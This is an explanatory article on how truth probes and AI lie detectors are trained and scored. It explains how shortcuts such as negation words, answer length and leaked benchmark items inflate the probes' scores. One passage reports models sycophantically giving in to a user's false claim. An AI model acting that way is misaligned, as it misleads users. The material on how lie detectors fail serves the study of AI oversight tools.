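# Shortcuts, Entity Leakage and Held-Out Splits in the Evaluation of Truth Probes

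## How truth probes are trained and tested, and how a shortcut arises

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers give the language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, statements whose truth they already know, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit the classifier to those numbers. The language model stays unchanged. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image-recognition networks. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell applied it to truth, with the first true-false dataset designed for testing on held-out topics. They had in mind a classifier that could run beside a chatbot and mark or delete statements that the model's activations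 indicate are false.

A probe can score well on this task for reasons that have little to do with truth, and the usual test will not distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth.

### The parts of a truth probe

Truth probes are trained and tested on a list of statements, each labeled 1 if true and 0 if false. One widely used list comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which filled in the sentence "The city of X is in Y" with cities and countries. The fixed sentence pattern is the template, the city that fills X is the subject, and the country that fills Y is the object. "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" has the label 1, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" has the label 0. Marks and Tegmark took cities of more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city.

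Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Many of the world's large cities are in China, so if they had picked evenly from a list of all countries, nearly every sentence ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have predicted the label from the last word.

A language model splits a statement into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation and written *h*. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

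Probes usually read the activation at the last token, which in the cities statements is the full stop. Each token's activation can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark also had experimental evidence for reading there. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement about Toronto, then on the same prompt with "Chicago" in its place, which made the statement false. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time. The activations at the statement's final word and full stop were among those that pushed the model's verdict towards TRUE.

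The probe turns the activation into a probability that the statement is true:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives *p* ≈ 0.88, a total of −2 gives *p* ≈ 0.12, and a total of 0 gives 0.5. Poulis and colleagues modify this formula by subtracting the average activation first and dropping *b*, while Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of the linear formula.

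Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make *p* high on true statements and low on false ones. The usual penalty for one statement with label *y* is −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*), and its gradient with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*h*. If *w* and *b* start at zero, every statement initially gets *p* = 0.5. If half the statements are true, the first training step then moves *w* in the direction of the average true activation minus the average false activation. Marks and Tegmark also use this difference of averages as a probe, without further fitting. Truth enters the calculation only through the labels, so anything else that differs on average between the true and false statements enters it in the same way.

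### Splits and scores

Researchers test a probe on statements set aside from its training data. *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives the standard reason: a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score on those examples but could still fail to predict anything new. Researchers can choose the test statements in more than one way.

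A random split assigns each statement to training or test independently of the others, so the true statement about Baghdad may be in training and the false one in test.

A grouped split keeps all statements that share a feature, such as a city, template or topic, together in either the training set or the test set. If the statements are grouped by city, both Baghdad statements go into the same set, but a country may still appear in both sets unless the split also separates countries.

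When Marks and Tegmark tested a probe on the same kind of statement it was trained on, they trained it on a random 80% of the dataset and tested it on the other 20%. Poulis and colleagues split their 1,594 statements about cities into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test statements that the probe gets right. Much of the literature instead reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* explains how to compute it by counting pairs, using a medical test that ranks patients by their risk of disease. If half of 478 test statements are true, there are 239 × 239 = 57,121 pairs of a true and a false statement, and AUROC is the share of pairs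 in which the true statement scores higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where one puts the line between "true" and "false", which is convenient but hides some failures.

An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement scores above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, false statements outrank true ones more often than the reverse, and at 0 they do so in every pair. A score near 0 therefore means that the probe has picked up something closely tied to truth on those test statements, but with the sign reversed.

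This happens with real probes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative cities statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on test statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. The affirmative test set alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers to layer 4.

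### How a shortcut arises

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For truth probes, it is more convenient to use the word for the feature behind such a rule, which is any feature other than the statement's truth that predicts the label in the dataset. A probe learns a shortcut only if the feature is present in the activation and training puts weight on it.

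The activations a probe reads usually contain the information a shortcut needs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for the standard design of language model, two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They searched for exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models and found none. So in principle the activation at the full stop determines the whole statement, including its words, names, length and polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). The theorem does not show that a linear probe can recover any of these, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Marks and Tegmark found more direct evidence for some surface features. When they plotted activations from LLaMA-2-7B for statements comparing two numbers, the points clustered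 by whether the statement contained the token "eighty". When they read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, they sometimes found a cluster of sentences ending in "China", both true and false.

The same activation may well also contain a truth signal. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way it could arise. True statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that separates the two predicts the following words better. In the paper's one-layer toy model, training on such text produced a linear separation of true from false statements. But the probe's training procedure cannot distinguish this signal from the others in the activation.

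A probe can put weight on a shortcut even when the truth feature alone would classify every training example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for linear classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest training example. Such a classifier uses a correlated feature as well as the intended one if the correlated feature separates the examples nearest the line.

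For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a truth signal and a cue. Two true statements are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two false ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the truth signal classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training that maximises the margin selects it over the first probe. However, it misclassifies a new true statement at (1, −2), where the truth signal is weak and the cue has the opposite sign, while the truth-only probe still classifies it correctly.

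This may not fully carry over to truth probes. Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on other concepts, and the fitting procedure in the probe formula above approaches the maximum margin only if the examples are separable and training runs for a very long time. The first condition is easy to meet. With 1,116 training statements and 4,096 numbers in each activation, some choice of *w* will fit almost any assignment of labels, even a random one. Many different probes therefore fit the training set perfectly, and a perfect fit does not show which of them training has found.

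A random test set doesn't show whether a probe has learned truth or a shortcut. It comes from the same pool as the training set, so whatever correlated with truth in training also correlates with it in the test. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

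### A cue that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, and the word "indeed" happens to occur in 450 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones. This cue agrees with the label in 900 of the 1,000 statements. Suppose also that a probe's output depends only on this word, with a high *p* where it occurs and a low *p* where it does not.

On a random split with 200 test statements, the cue agrees with the label in about 180, and the probe scores 90%. On a test set where half of the true statements and half of the false ones contain the word, the same probe scores 50%. If the word occurs in 10% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, the probe scores 10%. Its accuracy equals *q*, the share of test statements in which the cue agrees with the label.

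AUROC gives the same figure here. If the cue is equally reliable on true and false statements, a true statement outranks a false one with probability *q*² and ties with it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Counting ties as half gives *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*.

Compare a probe that does read a truth signal, and errs on one statement in ten whether or not the cue is there:

| Test set | Cue agrees with label | Cue-only probe | Truth-reading probe |
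|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cue balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cue reversed | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Testing on the random split cannot distinguish them, however many statements it contains, because a larger test set only makes the 90% estimate more precise.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports nearly the same experiment with images instead of statements. The task was to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. Colour alone would have given about 85% and 10%, so the network seems to have relied mostly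 on colour and a little on shape. The same kind of network trained on grey versions of the images was less accurate in training but scored 73.0% on the test images.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also tested probes with a reversed cue, using questions in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and a wrong answer follows it. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its reply is either "(13)" or "[11]". They ran earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on Llama 3.3 70B, and all but one had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones. A truth probe that they had trained on the cities statements and on Spanish translations, with negated versions of both, scored 0.070. A version adapted to chats scored only 0.105, so the unfamiliar chat format does not account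 for the failure. Both versions had scored at least 0.98 on another of the paper's tests, in which the false answer was the more probable text, so they were not simply following probable wording.

A probe meant to warn that a model is asserting falsehoods is trained on statements prepared by researchers, but it has to work on whatever the model says in ordinary use, where nobody labels the statements. von Klinski and colleagues tested something closer to that situation by having models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One lie detector, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", had an AUROC of 0.901 when the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. In that arrangement, the opening instruction alone was enough to identify the label. When both honest and false answers followed the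 character's instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.328, meaning the detector tended to rate true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones.

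## Words that predict the label

In the role-playing test, the cue was in the instruction before the answer, but in many datasets it is in the true and false items. Some words occur more often in the true items, so a classifier can predict the label by counting them, without using any facts.

### How the wording comes to differ

Marks and Tegmark made the false statements in their cities dataset by changing only the country in true ones. Question-and-answer benchmarks rarely match true and false answers this closely, because the two kinds of answer serve different purposes or come from different writers.

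In TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of questions that invite a common misconception, some words predict whether an answer is true. The false answers repeat the misconception, and the true answers often have to deny it. For example, when a question asks what happens if you break a mirror, the false answer is that you will have bad luck, and the true answer is that nothing bad happens. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, counted negative words in the benchmark's 790 pairs of a true and a false answer. "Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, "not" in 96 true and 38 false, and "no" in 195 true and 49 false. A rule that calls an answer true only if it contains "no" would therefore be right on 936 of the 1,580 answers (195 true and 741 false), or 59%.

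True answers in TruthfulQA also contain more hedges, such as "probably" and "generally", presumably because accurate answers more often need qualifying. The difference is small, with roughly five hedges per thousand words in true answers and two in false ones.

The second problem arises when a language model writes the false answers and the true ones come from somewhere else. Answers written by one model tend to share phrasing and length, so these features predict the false label. *HaluEval* (2023) is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the source material. An automatic two-step process produced the 10,000 hallucinated answers in its question-answering part, and they are several times as long as the correct ones. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs a conclusion from a research abstract with a false answer written by a model.

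### Measuring the leak

A text-only classifier measures how well the wording predicts the label. It uses the same labels and split as the probe, but its input is word counts from the text instead of the activation *h*. It can be a logistic regression, which has the same formula as the probe. A common input is TF-IDF, which counts each word in a text and gives more weight to words that few other texts contain. If the classifier scores well above chance on test items, the wording predicts the label in that dataset.

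Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for four published probing studies, of which only Marks and Tegmark's is about truth. He calls the text-only score the floor and rescales the probe's score against it:

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score the full input allows, and Garg sets it to 1 for truth. A probe at the floor gets 0, and a perfect probe gets 1. His text-only classifiers use short runs of letters and words, and their accuracy is near chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. So this kind of wording cannot explain the probes' high scores on those datasets.

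The exceptions are two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the text-only classifiers reach 0.97 to 0.99. In "X is larger than Y", a classifier can give large numbers a high weight in the first position and a low weight in the second, so that the sum of the weights compares the two. A high text-only score can therefore mean that simple counts are enough to work out the truth, rather than that true and false statements differ in style. Even so, a probe's score on these two datasets is poor evidence that the language model has a general truth signal, because a probe would need only the identity of the two numbers.

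Garg also trained text-only classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Those trained on the two number datasets scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reach 0.97. That gives *U* = (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The probes therefore learned more from the number statements than which number words go with which label.

### Six features of an answer

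Namjoo and colleagues audited TruthfulQA with far less information than Garg's letter and word counts. They computed six numbers from each answer and ignored the question:

- whether the answer begins with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of its words that are hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the number of different words divided by the total number

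They put the six features on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, keeping both answers to a question in the same part, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. To estimate chance performance under the same procedure, they repeated the audit many times, swapping the labels at random within pairs, and got an average AUROC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017.

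For comparison, the best language model on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard scored 66.9% in May 2026. The two figures measure different things, since the language models saw the questions, but it is awkward for a truthfulness benchmark that six counts are enough to score in the same range.

Most of the leak comes from negation. The AUROC falls to 0.592 without the two negation features, compared with 0.674 without the three features for length and word variety and 0.707 without the hedge feature. Removing only the feature for an opening negation barely changes the AUROC (0.714), because the negation count already includes the opening word. The list of negation words was short, so Namjoo and colleagues added 13 more, such as "without", "lacks" and "hardly", but this changed the AUROC by less than 0.0002.

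They also warn against reading too much into the role of negation. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, which a person who knows the facts would often deny, so negation is more common in the true answers. But it is still a shortcut. A probe trained on these answers can learn that denials are true, which is wrong for any dataset with as many false denials as true ones.

The same six features give very different results on other benchmarks:

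| Benchmark | Task | AUROC of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct or hallucinated answer | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct or hallucinated medical answer | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True answer or misconception | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.550 |
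| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Which of two solutions works | 0.509 |

On HaluEval QA, nearly all of the leak comes from length, and the AUROC drops to 0.544 without the features for length and word variety. Length accounts for less of the leak on MedHallu, where word count alone gives 0.710 and the other features add a good deal. FEVER is the closest of these benchmarks to truth-probe datasets because its items are short factual claims, and its leak is small by this measure. However, the six features were designed for TruthfulQA, so a low score on another benchmark may only mean that it has different cues.

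### Removing the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues then looked for a large subset of TruthfulQA on which their classifier would do little better than chance. Trying every subset is out of the question with 790 pairs, so their algorithm, Audit-Prune, removes one pair at a time. It needs a score for how much each pair contributes to the leak:

*b*(*i*) = Σ |β(*f*)| · |*d*(*i*, *f*)| · *s*(*i*, *f*)

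The sum runs over the six features. β(*f*) is the logistic regression's weight on feature *f*. The gap *d*(*i*, *f*), in standard deviations, is the feature's value for the true answer of pair *i* minus its value for the false answer. The last factor, *s*(*i*, *f*), is 1 if this gap has the same sign as the average gap in the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negation count and 0.1 for word count, and true answers tend to have more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher than the false one in negation count and one lower in word count. The negation difference follows the general pattern and adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score. The length difference goes against the pattern and adds nothing, so the total is 1.6. A pair whose true answer has fewer negations than its false one scores zero for negation, and the algorithm tends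 to keep it. This is sensible because such pairs make negation less predictive of the label.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit the classifier to all the pairs and measure its AUROC by cross-validation, with pairs kept together.
2. If the AUROC is above the target, compute *b* for every pair and remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Recompute the standard deviations, the average gaps and the weights on the remaining pairs.
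4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUROC reaches the target.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any pair that leaves the AUROC at or below the target, until no more can return.

With a target of 0.53, this leaves 476 pairs, including 89 added back in the last step. On these 476 pairs, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 0.522. When Namjoo and colleagues skipped the refitting in step 3, instead ranking the pairs once at the start and removing them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

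They compared the result with AFLite, an older filtering method. AFLite represents each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. In each round of their version, AFLite trains 64 classifiers on random halves of the pairs, tests them on the other halves, and removes the ten pairs that they predict best. When AFLite had cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the six features still had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.715 on random subsets of the same size.

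This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it measures success by the six-feature AUROC, which Audit-Prune minimises. AFLite removes whatever is easy to predict from an embedding, which may include pairs that are easy because of their meaning. It could also remove cues that the six features miss, but the comparison would not show this.

The subset also has a different mix of topics. All 37 of TruthfulQA's categories keep at least one pair, but only 6 of 22 pairs on superstitions and 3 of 16 on nutrition remain, compared with 19 of 23 on people with easily confused names. This fits the caveat about negation, because balancing the wording removes most of the pairs on topics where the truth is usually a denial.

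The audit by Namjoo and colleagues puts a limit only on how well these six features of the answers can predict the label, and they do not claim that the 476 pairs are free of leaks. They cite Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small language model to choose between the two TruthfulQA answers without seeing the question. The model chose correctly 83% of the time. It is hard to know how much of that accuracy comes from wording, because a language model also encodes facts and can often identify a misconception without the question. A text-only classifier is easiest to interpret when it is too simple to encode facts about the world, but a classifier that simple also misses subtler cues.

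### A similarity score as the control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for the same kind of leak in hallucination detection. They ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B over six datasets, and a few of the detectors on eleven more models. These detectors predict whether an answer is hallucinated, which is similar to a truth probe's task but not identical. The two most relevant here are a logistic version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which reads a single layer at the last token, and DRIFT, the paper's own probe. DRIFT averages the activations over the answer at four upper layers and uses the differences between layers.

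Hussain and Kantarcioglu divide the datasets into two groups. For HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, they describe prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. For the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, they describe answers that a model wrote freely and that received a label afterwards. As a control, they compute a text score that they call TxtEmb:

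TxtEmb = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The cosine is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of TxtEmb's on the same dataset, the paper attributes the detector's success to the text.

| Dataset | Six features | TxtEmb | DRIFT | Azaria and Mitchell's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
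| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 0.971 (HaluEval items only) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not tested | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a rerun where the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. This is the clearest evidence of a leak, but the labels changed along with the answers, so some of the fall may come from harder cases.

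Other detectors show a similar drop between datasets. Three that scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on HaluEval scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents. This comparison is weaker because the task changes along with the format. Many of the 22 detectors also scored too low on HaluEval to drop much further. Five well-known ones scored between 0.45 and 0.56 there, even with the answers in the prompt.

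Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. In its summary, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the main results one method scores 0.39 and another 0.78. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table of additional checks. The broad finding about HaluEval does not depend on these figures, because Namjoo and colleagues found the leak independently.

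TxtEmb is a doubtful control. The printed formula gives the correct and hallucinated answers to a question the same score. If two questions have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, their correct answers score 0.8 and 0.3, and so do their hallucinated ones. Across the four comparisons of a correct answer with a hallucinated one, the correct answer scores higher once, lower once and the same twice, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same holds for any number of questions if each contributes one answer of each kind. TruthfulQA has 817 of each in this study, yet TxtEmb's reported AUROC there is 0.69. The experiments must therefore have used something other than the printed formula, or items that do not pair up as the counts suggest.

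Perhaps the code compared each answer with the reference answer. That would separate the classes, but only by giving the control the correct answers. Among the cities statements, for example, a program could mark "The city of Baghdad is in China" as false because it differs from the correct sentence, even though nothing about its style suggests that it is false. Such a control would score perfectly even on a dataset whose wording doesn't leak the label.

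A control classifier can reasonably use the correct answer if the language model's prompt also contains it, because the model's activations could then reflect a comparison between the given answer and the correct one. For a probe that reads one answer at a time, a fair control uses only that answer. The six-feature classifier does this and still reaches 0.973 on HaluEval.

### Is HaluBench free of the artifact?

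The two papers disagree most sharply about HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as one of their two clean datasets and get their main positive result from it, an AUROC of 0.91 for both DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's probe. Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are copied verbatim from HaluEval QA, with the original labels. On those items, their six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 without using the question or the source passage.

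Other descriptions of HaluBench support Namjoo and colleagues. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists HaluEval's question-answering samples among the six benchmarks it takes from HaluBench. *Provenance* (2024) describes HaluBench as 15,000 context, question and answer triples labelled for hallucination. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each entry contains a passage, a question, an answer and a label. So the answers come with the dataset, and the model under test does not write them.

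Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench items, 250 with each label, but do not say which sources they came from. About 336 of the items would be from HaluEval if they sampled each source in proportion to its size, and none would be if they used only the other sources.

Several details in their paper suggest that the sample included HaluEval items, or at least items with a similar cue. TxtEmb has an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50 for the freely written datasets. DRIFT has an AUROC of 0.725 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, the highest for any pair of different datasets. In the other direction it reaches only 0.560, which is harder to explain by a shared cue. The best detector on HaluBench was also about as good with 20 training examples as with the full training set. A single coarse cue such as length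 could explain that, but so could a very strong hallucination signal.

The 0.91 cannot count as a result on clean data until someone runs an answer-only classifier on the same 500 items, though none of this proves that the score is an artifact.

### What a high text-only score establishes

A high text-only score shows that a shortcut is available to a probe, but not that the probe uses it. On HaluEval, with the same model, Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an AUROC of only 0.54, while DRIFT had 0.96. Both had access to activations computed from text with a very strong cue, but only DRIFT's score is consistent with using it.

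*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) shows how hard it is to go further by comparing scores. In its conversations, a user made a false claim, the model corrected it, and the user insisted. The model then either gave in or kept to its position. Probes on the model's activations learned to separate these two outcomes, so they detect sycophancy and not truth. Baez and colleagues balanced the average length of the conversations beforehand and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the replies as a control.

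For Gemma-3-12B-IT, the text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 and the probe 0.98. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.88 and 0.91. The gap on Llama was wider when the user pressed an opinion instead of a false claim, with 0.84 for the classifier and 0.92 for the probe. Baez and colleagues conclude that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, and that the Llama probe captures at least a little more than the text classifier.

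On Gemma, the near-tie has two explanations. The probe may respond to phrases such as "You are absolutely right", or to some internal state of giving in that nearly always comes with such phrases. Either would produce 0.98. Sycophancy is also a special case, because giving in consists largely of saying certain things, so the words are a legitimate guide to the label. Factual statements are different, because containing the word "not" doesn't make a statement any truer.

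A clear margin over the text-only classifier is better but still inconclusive evidence. The activation depends only on the text and the model, so a probe that beats a word counter may have found a subtler feature of the wording, such as word order, that the counter could not use. The margin is more informative when the text-only classifier is stronger.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore scores each probe by its margin over the strongest of four baselines. The simplest baseline uses the words of the question, and the one with the most information also uses the question's subject area and expected difficulty. His probes read the activation at the end of the question and predict whether the model's answer will be correct, not whether a statement is true. On 784 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage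 points, less than the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points worse than the baseline. With Llama 3.2 3B and two other sets of questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points.

Kazei points out that even these margins slightly overstate the probe's advantage. He compares the probe's best result over 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which gives the probe more opportunities to score well by chance. The expected margin would be a little above zero even with no real signal.

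A more direct test is to reverse the cue, as in the experiment with coloured digits. Namjoo and colleagues did this with 131 new pairs on misconceptions. They had a language model write the false answers with an opening negation, a hedge and more words, and the true answers as short, plain assertions. They then trained logistic classifiers on activations from six language models, using TruthfulQA answers, which makes these classifiers truth probes in all but name. A second set of 131 pairs, on neutral factual questions, had no instructions about style. The scores are the share of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, so chance is 0.5:

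| Model | Reversed cues, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed cues, random 476 | Reversed cues, pruned 476 | Natural wording, all 790 | Natural wording, pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
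| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored the false answer higher in almost three pairs out of four, so it had learned something about style from TruthfulQA. Training on the pruned pairs raised its score to 0.450, while training on a random subset of the same size did not help, so the improvement came from which pairs were left, not how many. The probes on SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3.5-mini show the same pattern. For the three Qwen models, the difference between training on the full set and the pruned set is too small to distinguish from chance. All six probes had the same cue available but seem to have relied on it to very different degrees.

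The reversed answers are oddly worded, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. One false answer about Napoleon's height begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards". A probe could fail on a sentence like that because the language model doesn't represent its meaning accurately. But awkward wording alone would not explain why the same probes did better after training on the pruned pairs, since the test sentences were identical.

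## Statement and answer length

The way a dataset is written can accidentally make length predict the label. In HaluEval, for example, the hallucinated answers are several times as long as the correct ones. Length can also predict the label when a language model answers questions freely and a grader labels the answers afterwards, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) suggests two reasons for this tendency. A model that has made something up may add context to keep the answer coherent, and an early error may lead to further errors that make the answer longer. Both are plausible, though the paper does not test them. The pattern also appears in *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of model-written answers about chest X-rays, where length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782.

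### How a probe can pick up length

A probe's only input is the activation, so it can use length only if the activation encodes it. The last token's activation can encode length because it draws on all the earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the *n* tokens so far, and one of the values it averages is 1 at the first token and 0 at every other token. The last token then receives 1/*n*, which is 0.1 after 10 tokens and 0.04 after 25. A linear probe that puts a positive weight on this value will score short texts above long ones.

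DRIFT averages over the tokens of an answer, and this average also carries information about length, even if the model doesn't represent length. Anything that occurs exactly once per answer, such as a closing full stop, has weight 1/*n* in the average, where *n* is the number of tokens.

### What length achieves on its own

*The Illusion of Progress* compared length with several hallucination detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It used between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were right. Two of the detectors, Eigenscore and eRank, are computed from activations, though none is a trained probe. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, and the two entropy scores measure the model's uncertainty over several sampled answers.

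| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
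| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Spread of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

On Mistral, only semantic entropy outperforms average length. On Llama, most of the detectors outperform average length, but the spread of the lengths does slightly better than Eigenscore. Length is therefore a strong baseline, although the best length score differs between the two models, and choosing the better one after seeing the results overstates how well length performs.

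The paper suggests that Eigenscore and eRank may mainly detect length, because their correlations with it are high. But a score that detects errors could also correlate with length if wrong answers tend to be longer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) separates these explanations for a different score, the model's confidence at the first token of its answer. For Llama on the PopQA dataset, the correlation between confidence and length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some sensitivity to length remained.

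A rough calculation rules out correctness as the whole explanation for the correlation between Eigenscore and length on Mistral. If the two were related only through correctness, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with correctness. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, assuming bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The product would then be about 0.11, far below the reported 0.894.

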